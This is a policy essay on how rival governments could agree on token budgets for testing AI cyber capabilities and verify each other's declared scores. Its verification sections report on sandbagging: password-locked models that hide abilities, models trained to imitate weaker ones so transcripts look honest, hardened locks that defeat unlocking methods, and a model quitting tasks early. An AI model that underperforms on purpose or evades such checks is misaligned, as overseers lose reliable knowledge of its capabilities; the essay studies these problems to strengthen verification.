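A certificate would be more useful if it listed the methods the testers had tried. Without that list, governments have a reason to experiment less, because the fewer improvements a government knows about, the more easily its official can sign.

### One common score and one best score

> Each party shall report one score under the common protocol and one under the conditions its developers find best, and shall list every difference between the two.

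A's government reports a score of 46 with the common budget of 10 million tokens and 58 with a best effort at 100 million, and B's reports 45 and 50. The common-budget scores are for comparing the models, and the best-effort scores are for judging how dangerous each could be.

SPEC has long experience with such pairs. Its CPU 2026 tests measure how fast a computer runs 52 demanding programs, divided into four groups. Testers can change the settings of the compiler, the software that turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor. For the "base" score, they must use the same settings for all programs in a group that are written in the same language. For the "peak" score, they may tune the settings for each program separately. SPEC intends the base score to reflect what users would get if they care about speed but don't want to spend time tuning individual programs. SPEC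 kept this distinction from the 2017 edition when it replaced the tests.

SPEC makes peak scores optional but will not publish one on its website without the base score. Governments could adopt that rule unchanged, since it prevents anyone from publishing an impressive number without a comparable one beside it.

Another of SPEC's rules would be dangerous for states to copy. It lets a tester report a base result as a peak result, because every base result already meets the looser conditions for peak. This does no harm among companies, because a company that skips the tuning only makes its own product look slow. But a government that wanted to hide A's ability could declare 46 as both its common score and its best score. The best score therefore needs a minimum budget or a signed certificate of its own.

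SPEC also excludes prototype and experimental techniques. Every component of a tested system must be generally available to customers, normally within three months. This suits buyers, who want to know what they will get, but a rival government worries most about the methods that nobody can buy.

MLPerf is more accommodating, with a separate category for experimental and internal systems. Governments could likewise declare unreleased models under a separate label. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require anyone who compares an Open result with a Closed one to list every way the Open result would fail the Closed rules. Such a list would help a government judge how much of a rival's best score came from the model and how much from the effort spent on elicitation.

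MLCommons can enforce its guidelines in a way that no one could between states. Violators have three business days to take down a misleading claim, and MLCommons can bar them from submitting results. A government that objected to a rival's declaration could complain or stop sending its own.

### A curve with its slope

> Each party shall report its scores at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens per attempt, and the gain from doubling the budget from 50 to 100 million.

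A's government would report 34, 46 and 58, with a gain of about 3.6 points from the last doubling. B's would report 40, 45 and 50, with a gain of about 1.5. Either government could see from these figures that the ranking depends on the budget and roughly where it changes, and that A would probably pull further ahead with more tokens. The curve also makes the negotiation somewhat less contentious because each government can have its preferred budget included, though they would still have to agree on the largest one.

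The table lists the scores each government could honestly report under the five sample clauses, assuming it can choose a budget between 10 and 100 million tokens where the clause leaves that open.

| Form of rule | Model A | Model B | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | 46 | 45 | A by 1 |
| Minimum effort | 46 to 58 | 45 to 50 | between B by 4 and A by 13 |
| Signed best effort | 53 to 58 | 45 to 50 | A by 3 to 13 |
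| Two scores: common | 46 | 45 | A by 1 |
| Two scores: best | 46 to 58 | 45 to 50 | between B by 4 and A by 13 |
| Capability curve | 34, 46, 58 | 40, 45, 50 | B by 6, then A by 1, then A by 8 |

The slope is the least reliable part of the curve. If each government ran 100 tasks five times, A's gain of 3.6 points would come from 18 successes in the second half of the budget, and B's from seven or eight. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% margins would be about 1.6 points for A and 1.1 for B, so the ranges would overlap slightly. The uncertainty is larger than that because the five attempts at each task tend to succeed or fail together.

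A government could also flatten its curve by choosing a scaffold that wastes the extra tokens. Requiring the common scaffold would limit this, but the government's best score would then have to come from a separate test.

Some governments may object that a curve reveals too much. A rival that had stolen a copy of A, or hoped to, would learn how much it could gain by spending more on each task.

### Equal effort and equal burden

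A common token budget requires the same effort from both governments, but it takes up a larger share of computing capacity for the one with fewer chips. A test with 100 tasks, five attempts each and 100 million tokens per attempt can use up to 50 billion tokens. That is 5% of a day's capacity for a government whose computers can process a trillion tokens a day, and half a day's capacity for one whose computers can process 100 billion. The government with fewer chips might reasonably ask for a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt for its own tests, which would make the burden equal.

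However, equal burdens would spoil the comparison, because the scores would partly measure how many chips each country has. If A's government were the one short of chips, it would report 46 and B's would report 50, reversing the order they would have at equal budgets. If B's were short of chips, A would appear to lead by 13 points instead of 8.

The best argument for equal burdens applies to large-scale work, such as running thousands of agents at once. A country short of chips cannot give its model 100 million tokens for every task, so a score from a smaller budget better reflects everyday use. But a single serious cyberattack may need only a handful of long attempts, which any government with an advanced model can run. Governments that want to know about scale would do better to ask for a separate declaration of computing capacity.

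The burden may also be smaller than it seems. At the prices of UK AISI's simulated network attack, 500 attempts with 100 million tokens each would cost about $42,500 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $600 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices understate the burden on a country that can't buy more chips, but here the model from the country under export controls was much cheaper to test. The simplest concession would be a later deadline, since slower chips can process the same number of tokens if given more time.

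### Raising the budget as models improve

Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets, so a budget that is generous when governments sign an agreement will soon be too small. The governments could raise it on a fixed schedule, raise it whenever tests show that scores have not levelled off, or let a committee decide.

A schedule for raising the token budget is predictable and avoids reopening the negotiation, but the rate is hard to choose. UK AISI's estimate that the time horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months implies that the tasks models can complete become about six times longer each year. Its comparison of tokens with human working time suggests that tasks six times longer need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens. A budget of 10 million tokens would therefore have to rise to between 120 and 345 million after two years, so negotiators could be wrong by nearly a factor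 of three even if the trend held exactly.

A plateau test adjusts the budget to each model. Testers keep doubling it until a doubling adds less than an agreed amount, say 2 points. Model B gains 1.5 points per doubling, so its testers could stop at 2 million tokens and report 41.5%, even though these small gains would add up to a score of 50% at 100 million. Model A gains 3.6 points per doubling, so its testers would have to keep doubling until they reached some upper limit. A poor scaffold also makes the test easier to pass, because a model that starts repeating itself will level off early. The test is better for detecting that a budget is too small than for deciding when to stop.

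A technical committee could take all of this into account, and existing bodies work this way. An MLCommons committee oversees the review and publication of MLPerf results. SPEC reserves the right to remove benchmarks, change workloads or require new tests, and it announces a transition period when its rules change substantially. Treaty bodies tend to be slower. The published text of the Chemical Weapons Convention includes changes to its annexes that took effect in 1999, 2005 and 2020, and a correction made in 2000. AI elicitation budgets would need to change at least once a year.

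A committee of two rivals could also deadlock, since any new budget might favour one side's model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement led by the United States and China that faces a similar problem. The draft allows changes to its limits on training after it takes effect, and it keeps the governing council small, with those two countries as its first members, so that fewer parties have to agree to a change. A small council speeds up decisions when the two countries agree, but it doesn't resolve a deadlock between them.

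A default would help, such as tripling the budget every year unless both governments approve a different figure. Blocking every proposal would then not stop the increase. Even staffing a committee may take time. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not identify who would staff the planned channel for AI incidents.

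Each increase also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. SPEC's fair-use rules, reproduced in Oracle's *Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) CPU 2017 benchmark results License*, forbid comparisons between different major releases of a benchmark. Governments tracking a rival's progress could not accept such a ban every year. With a capability curve, they could add a point at 1 billion tokens and keep the earlier points, so the record at 10 million would continue.

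### Full disclosure without a required effort

Some negotiators might prefer to drop the effort rule and require only a full account of what the testers did. Two governments could probably agree on a reporting form much sooner than on a budget, and the form would not go out of date as quickly. Reporting alone also would not oblige governments to find out how dangerous their models can be made. That work produces fine-tuned models and attack methods that thieves would want.

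SPEC relies heavily on disclosure. It considers a performance figure meaningful only if the tester states the conditions, and it requires enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. It employs no independent auditors and assumes testers are honest, although it encourages peer review. If a tester later discovers an undisclosed feature that affected performance, the published result must be updated.

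Those rules work because customers and competitors can buy the same machine and repeat the test, and because a careless test hurts the company that ran it. Neither condition holds for a secret model whose owner may want a low score. Suppose A's government reports 34% and discloses, accurately and in full, that it used 1 million tokens, while B's government reports 50% and discloses that it used 100 million. Everyone can see that the comparison is unfair, but nobody outside A's government can correct it, because the disclosure doesn't include the fact that A's score rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens.

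Full disclosure may also be harder to obtain than effort. A government might willingly run a model for 100 million tokens per attempt but refuse to describe the scaffold its cyber agency uses. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on a regulator that can halt development when a developer's justification is poor, and no regulator has authority over the United States or China.

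Disclosure is still a sensible first step and would fit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. Adding one score at a common budget would take little extra work and would give each government at least one number to compare with its own.

### What draft agreements include

Published proposals for international AI agreements give elicitation effort little attention. Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute and restricting research. Their draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. They argue that conservative limits are necessary because no one can reliably predict when models will develop dangerous capabilities. This is also a reason not to use declared scores to trigger a treaty's restrictions, since a developer may have already trained the dangerous model by the time it is scored. Declarations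 could still serve as a confidence-building measure, and Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence building and transparency before the full agreement.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its proposals on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gives evaluations a larger role. National safety institutes would test new models for dangerous capabilities and share the results with partners, at least in confidence. Partners have less reason than rivals to suspect that a low score came from a half-hearted test.

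*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closest to an effort rule. It lists "proof of sufficient capability elicitation", meaning evidence that a test would be reliable even if the developer or the model were sandbagging. According to a note beside the entry, such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems.

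## Checking that the agreed effort was made

Suppose two governments agree to allow 100 million tokens per attempt, and one of them declares a score of 46%. That may be the most its model can do with that budget. The model could also be Model A from the earlier example, which scores 46% if its testers stop at 10 million tokens and 58% if they use the full 100 million. Or it could be a stronger model tested in a poorly built scaffold. The rival government sees the same score in all three cases, so it needs evidence about how the test was run.

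### What the checker is allowed to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an outside evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal activity.

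The paper combines these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each giving evaluators more model access and information than the one before. Evaluations at every level last at least 20 business days, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

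These levels are for companies that invite evaluators in, and rival states would probably rank the types of access differently. Checkers get full transcripts and the scaffold's design only at AL3, although they can read both without access to the model. A government might let a rival query its model long before it let the rival see how its own testers work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a scale closer to what rivals need. Its lowest level is an audit of a few weeks with limited access, and its highest, called "treaty-grade", is continuous verification designed to catch active deception.

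### Transcripts and failure labels

A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Under METR's procedure, the checker receives the transcripts with a short explanation of each failure, and judges whether the testers correctly labelled it as a real limit or a spurious failure. This exposes broken tools, refusals, and easily fixed faults that the testers labelled as real limits. Seah and colleagues looked for nine such behaviours in transcripts, including repetitive searching and malformed tool calls. They found that one model often called a "give up" tool long before it ran out of tokens. METR counts that as a spurious failure, but the score does not distinguish it from other failures.

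Other states can check for some signs of poor elicitation with much less disclosure. METR gives the example of a model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of a ten-point task, which suggests crashes, unclear instructions or lucky guesses. A government could share the score of every run without revealing its scaffold.

Nobody can read the full record of 500 attempts at up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps a checker follow an agent's work and check an interpretation against the transcript, but sampling helps more. The declaring government could first hand over a digital fingerprint of its full set of transcripts, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a file. The checker would then choose which transcripts to read. If testers mishandled 10% of runs, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance ($1-0.9^{30}$) of including at least one mishandled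 run.

Transcripts show only what the testers tried, and they are weak evidence against sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging models harder to catch when the team that built them had trained them to copy a weaker model's actual answers, rather than just to follow instructions to underperform. The transcripts then look like honest work by a weaker model.

### Logs of tokens and compute

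A log lists how many tokens each attempt used and why the attempt ended. Checking it requires no access to the model and reveals little about the scaffold, so a log is probably the easiest record for a rival to obtain. If the log is genuine, it shows whether testers gave the model the agreed budget. The checker can also use it to reconstruct part of the capability curve. Seah and colleagues did this by counting a success only if it fell within a simulated limit, which they varied from 10,000 to 5 million tokens.

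High token use does not prove that a test was good. When Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python code, token use on the easier cyber benchmark rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other, while success rates fell slightly. The models spent the extra tokens working around the missing tool. A government could therefore meet a token-use requirement by making its test worse, so a rule should set the budget available to the model rather than the number of tokens it must use.

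A log is also just a file, and anyone can write one. Its value depends on whether something else confirms it.

### A reference model both sides can run

Two governments could already compare their elicitation procedures by running them on the same open-weight model and exchanging scores, without revealing anything about their own best models. The pilot described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* worked this way, and the institutes could tell from the scores alone that something was wrong with Singapore's setup. They needed each other's code and transcripts only to find the cause. Rival governments could exchange only scores and each look for faults in its own setup. The institutes also discussed registering test plans in advance, which would make it harder to choose settings after seeing the results.

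METR planned to publish an expected score for its own reference model after a full trial. Without such a figure, two governments with the same fault in their testing would get matching scores and not detect the fault.

Both open models in Seah and colleagues' exercise gained almost nothing beyond 1 million tokens, so testing with them could not have shown whether a scaffold works properly at 50 million. Kimi K3, which got partway through AISI's simulated network attack with a 100 million token limit, would be a better choice.

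The main weakness is that a matching score on the reference model shows only that the testers can run the procedure well. They could test that model carefully, because they know the rival will check the result, and then put less effort into testing their own model.

### A planted model with a hidden ability

In a harder test, the testers have to reach a password-locked model's full score, which the checker already knows, without using the password. METR suggests, but does not require, running the whole evaluation on such a model and confirming that the lock does not change the final score.

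Governments could use the rules of Taylor and colleagues' auditing game as a template. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The honest models could be no more than 5 points worse than the models they came from. To win, the testers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. Governments could drop these confidence requirements, because checking a declared score only requires testers to recover the hidden ability.

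This check can catch testers who rely on prompting alone, which often failed in the game, but it needs many attempts. If the locked and unlocked versions each make 100 independent attempts and succeed about half the time, the 95% margin on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the check could miss a lock that still hid 10 points. With 1,000 attempts each, the margin is about 4 points.

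The governments would also have to agree on how to lock the models. Hardened models have defeated every published method in some experiments, so failing to unlock one is weak evidence of low effort by the testers. Mixing planted models with ordinary ones would make it harder for the testers to tell which ones to treat with special care. Even then, the result applies only to the procedure they used that day, and they may use a weaker one on the model whose score is declared.

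### Repeating part of the test

The most direct check is for the other side to rerun part of the test on the declared model. To do this, it needs the tasks, the scaffold, and at least black-box access to the version the testers scored, or grey-box access if the score came after fine-tuning. A rerun catches invented scores, unspent effort budgets and the use of a weaker version.

The checker should compare average scores rather than results on individual tasks, because two honestly conducted runs would differ on many tasks. On the easier cyber benchmark in the joint exercise, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks, solving each in some of its ten attempts and failing it in others. The other model had mixed results on 39.

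Suppose the testers declare a score of 46% after 500 attempts and the model's true score at the agreed budget is 58%. A checker who makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With 250 attempts, the chance is nearly 90%. These figures assume independent attempts, so real checks would need somewhat more attempts. Detecting a small shortfall would require a repeat almost as large as the original test.

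A checker who repeats the test with the testers' scaffold can find out whether they reported their result truthfully, but not whether they could have got a higher score. Repeating it with the checker's own scaffold also tests the testers' effort, but a higher score may only mean that this scaffold happens to suit the model.

If a model is on public sale, a rival state can already run some of these checks without permission. Its testers will usually face safeguards that the declaring government's testers had switched off, so a score below the declared one proves little. A score above it is much harder for the declaring government to explain.

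### A contest to beat the score

Unlike the checks so far, a contest directly tests whether a better method exists, because it gives other teams a reason to find one. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite published scores that later teams far exceeded. One rose from 5% to 100% after straightforward changes to the scaffold. Another, for GPT-4o, rose from 40% to 92% in five weeks.

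Two researchers from Palisade Research ran a contest with a prize pool of $7,500. They chose 20 hacking challenges and, based on earlier tests of their own agent, expected AI to solve about half. That agent solved 14 in the contest, while four of the seven AI agents solved 19. One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, another took 17, and a third was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of task. Testers who had relied on Palisade's own agent would have declared a score of 70% when they could easily have reached 95%.

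A week later, Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5 of 62 challenges in a larger competition, while the best AI entry solved 20. Palisade had not built its agent to interact with outside machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. A contest can expose a poor scaffold within days. But the teams entered whole agents that did not all use the same model, so differences between models may explain part of the spread in scores.

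A contest may fail to beat a declared score because the best people stayed away. Palisade invited nine startups that build offensive AI to its contest and none accepted, although one it had not invited did enter. Many of the best people at eliciting a rival's military model would work for intelligence services, which would be very unlikely to publish their methods for a prize.

A team that beats the declared score proves that the score was too low, but not that the first testers broke the rules, because the winning method may be new. To count as evidence of a breach, the team's result should come only from methods that were public before the declaration, stay within the agreed budget, and beat the score by a wide enough margin. In the earlier example, the best-effort clause was a certification that no known method would add more than 5 points. If both teams make 500 independent attempts and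 succeed about half the time, the challengers need a lead of about 10 points to show that the true gain exceeds 5.

A state can't enter a secret model in an open contest to see whether others can beat its declared score. A team from another agency could try in private, but the rival state would then have to trust that team as well.

### Confirming that the computation took place

Transcripts and logs are useful only if the declared model really produced them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between confirming that declared uses of computing power are accurate and compliant and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A government's claim that it gave its model 100 million tokens per attempt requires the first check. If the government also claims to have no better result elsewhere, that requires the second, which is far harder.

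The simplest method is replay, in which the checker feeds a transcript back through the model and compares the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that matching internal activity shows only that a text is consistent with the model. A cheat could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and record the matching activity. *DiFR* (2025) mostly prevents this by fixing the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, which leaves the declaring side almost no freedom to choose a different text. Checkers can already use this method on open-weight models, most simply by asking for the most likely token at every step.

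A closed model has to be tested where neither side can steal from the other. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and signs the results. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic, in which an open model stood in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It reports that the testers, including Singapore's institute, never saw the model's parameters and that Google DeepMind never saw their prompts or the model's responses.

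Two rival states would try to break into each other's systems, which these partners were not doing. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protection features, and that a graduate student with a laptop had broken a certified Intel security chip in 2020. China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that it would be one to four years before enclaves could be used to prove that the model tested is the model in use. It left open whether existing chips could ever be secure enough.

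Cryptographic proofs would depend less on trusted chips, but they are still at the research stage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary processor check that a secret model produced a given answer and the hidden reasoning behind it, without learning even how many layers the model has. Faking the record afterwards would take at least as much computation as running the model honestly, so a government could not save on the agreed computing budget by faking it.

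Older methods of proving a model's computation take minutes per query, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026). At an assumed five minutes per query, proving a whole test of 500 attempts with 200 queries each would take one machine 347 days. Proving a random 1% of the queries would take under four days. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, notes that a mathematically sound proof can still describe the wrong computation, and that successful tests on honest records don't rule this out.

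Baker and colleagues also consider whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary espionage, power meters and devices that intercept data passing between chips. Most of their report concerns thousands of chips running for months, and they warn that small uses could hide within a power sensor's margin of error. A capability test is a small use, since the 50 billion tokens in the earlier example were 5% of one day's capacity for a government with plenty of chips.

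Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, but they work best when many people know the secret, and a testing team may have only a few members. The advantage of interviews over every technical method is that an interviewer can ask the testers whether they knew of a better scaffold.

### What checking gives away

The best evidence of effort is often the most dangerous to share. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts may reveal scaffolding methods, weaknesses in safeguards and information about specific pathogens. Grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, because evaluators can infer them from the token probabilities. A task that a rival has read is also useless for later tests, because the rival can train its models on it.

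Elicitation skill is a military asset. If a rival learns from a transcript how to get 95% from a model that its own testers had left at 70%, it may be able to use the same method on its own models immediately, without new training. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who visit several companies might accidentally carry know-how between them, but a state's inspectors might do so on purpose.

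Companies handle such risks by redacting documents, signing non-disclosure agreements and letting evaluators read files only on site. Non-disclosure agreements offer little protection between governments because no common court can enforce them. Redaction is risky because the scaffold's instructions, which a government most wants to hide, are also the best evidence of how hard it tried. Sampling limits how many tasks a checker sees, but a single transcript may contain the scaffold's full instructions.

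Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides guard. The checker would make sure that the agreed tests run inside, and the declaring government would control everything that leaves, perhaps allowing out only a pass or fail result. Building such a cluster looks more feasible than securing every AI chip, but no two rival states have built one. Securing tests is hard even within one country, and in October 2026 AISI described recent security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

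Privacy also limits what the checker can learn about effort. An enclave or a guarded cluster suits a fixed test whose code both sides have approved in advance, but in elicitation, testers read a failure, change something and try again. A human checker who does this inside the facility will remember what worked.

Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day check the effort, since their memory can be wiped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical "evaluations bot" that both countries build and trust. Current models can probably do much of the technical work, but each government would have to be sure that the other had not trained the auditor to miss problems.

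### Which breaches a rival could prove

The table assumes that the rival can run an open-weight model itself but can access a secret model only on terms set by the declaring government.

| Breach | Best evidence | Open-weight model | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller token budget than agreed | Replay with a fixed seed, or a repeat | Provable now | Provable with a guarded cluster or secure chips |
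| Weaker or refusing version tested | Comparison of the parameters' digital fingerprints | Provable now | Same as above |
| Broken tools or mislabelled failures | Sampled transcripts | Often provable now | Often, if the government shares transcripts |
| Agreed fine-tuning left out | A repeat with fine-tuning | Provable if the shortfall is large | Only with grey-box access |
| Half-hearted search for prompts or scaffolds | A contest | Shows a low score, not a lack of effort | Rarely provable |
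| Better method kept secret by another agency | Interviews and espionage | Rarely provable | Rarely provable |

The easiest breach to prove is a test that didn't allow the agreed budget, because the agreement gives a number to check the test against. A half-hearted search for better prompts is harder to prove because nobody specified what work the search should include, and it leaves the same record as an honest search that found nothing.

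Governments could narrow this gap by requiring each side to try a minimum number of changes to its prompts and scaffold on the development set, such as 30, and to keep all the results, including the failures. A checker in a guarded cluster could confirm that all 30 trials took place, rerun a few to see whether the scores were real, and notice if most of the changes were trivial. But a team that wanted a low score could still choose 30 plausible changes that it expected to fail.
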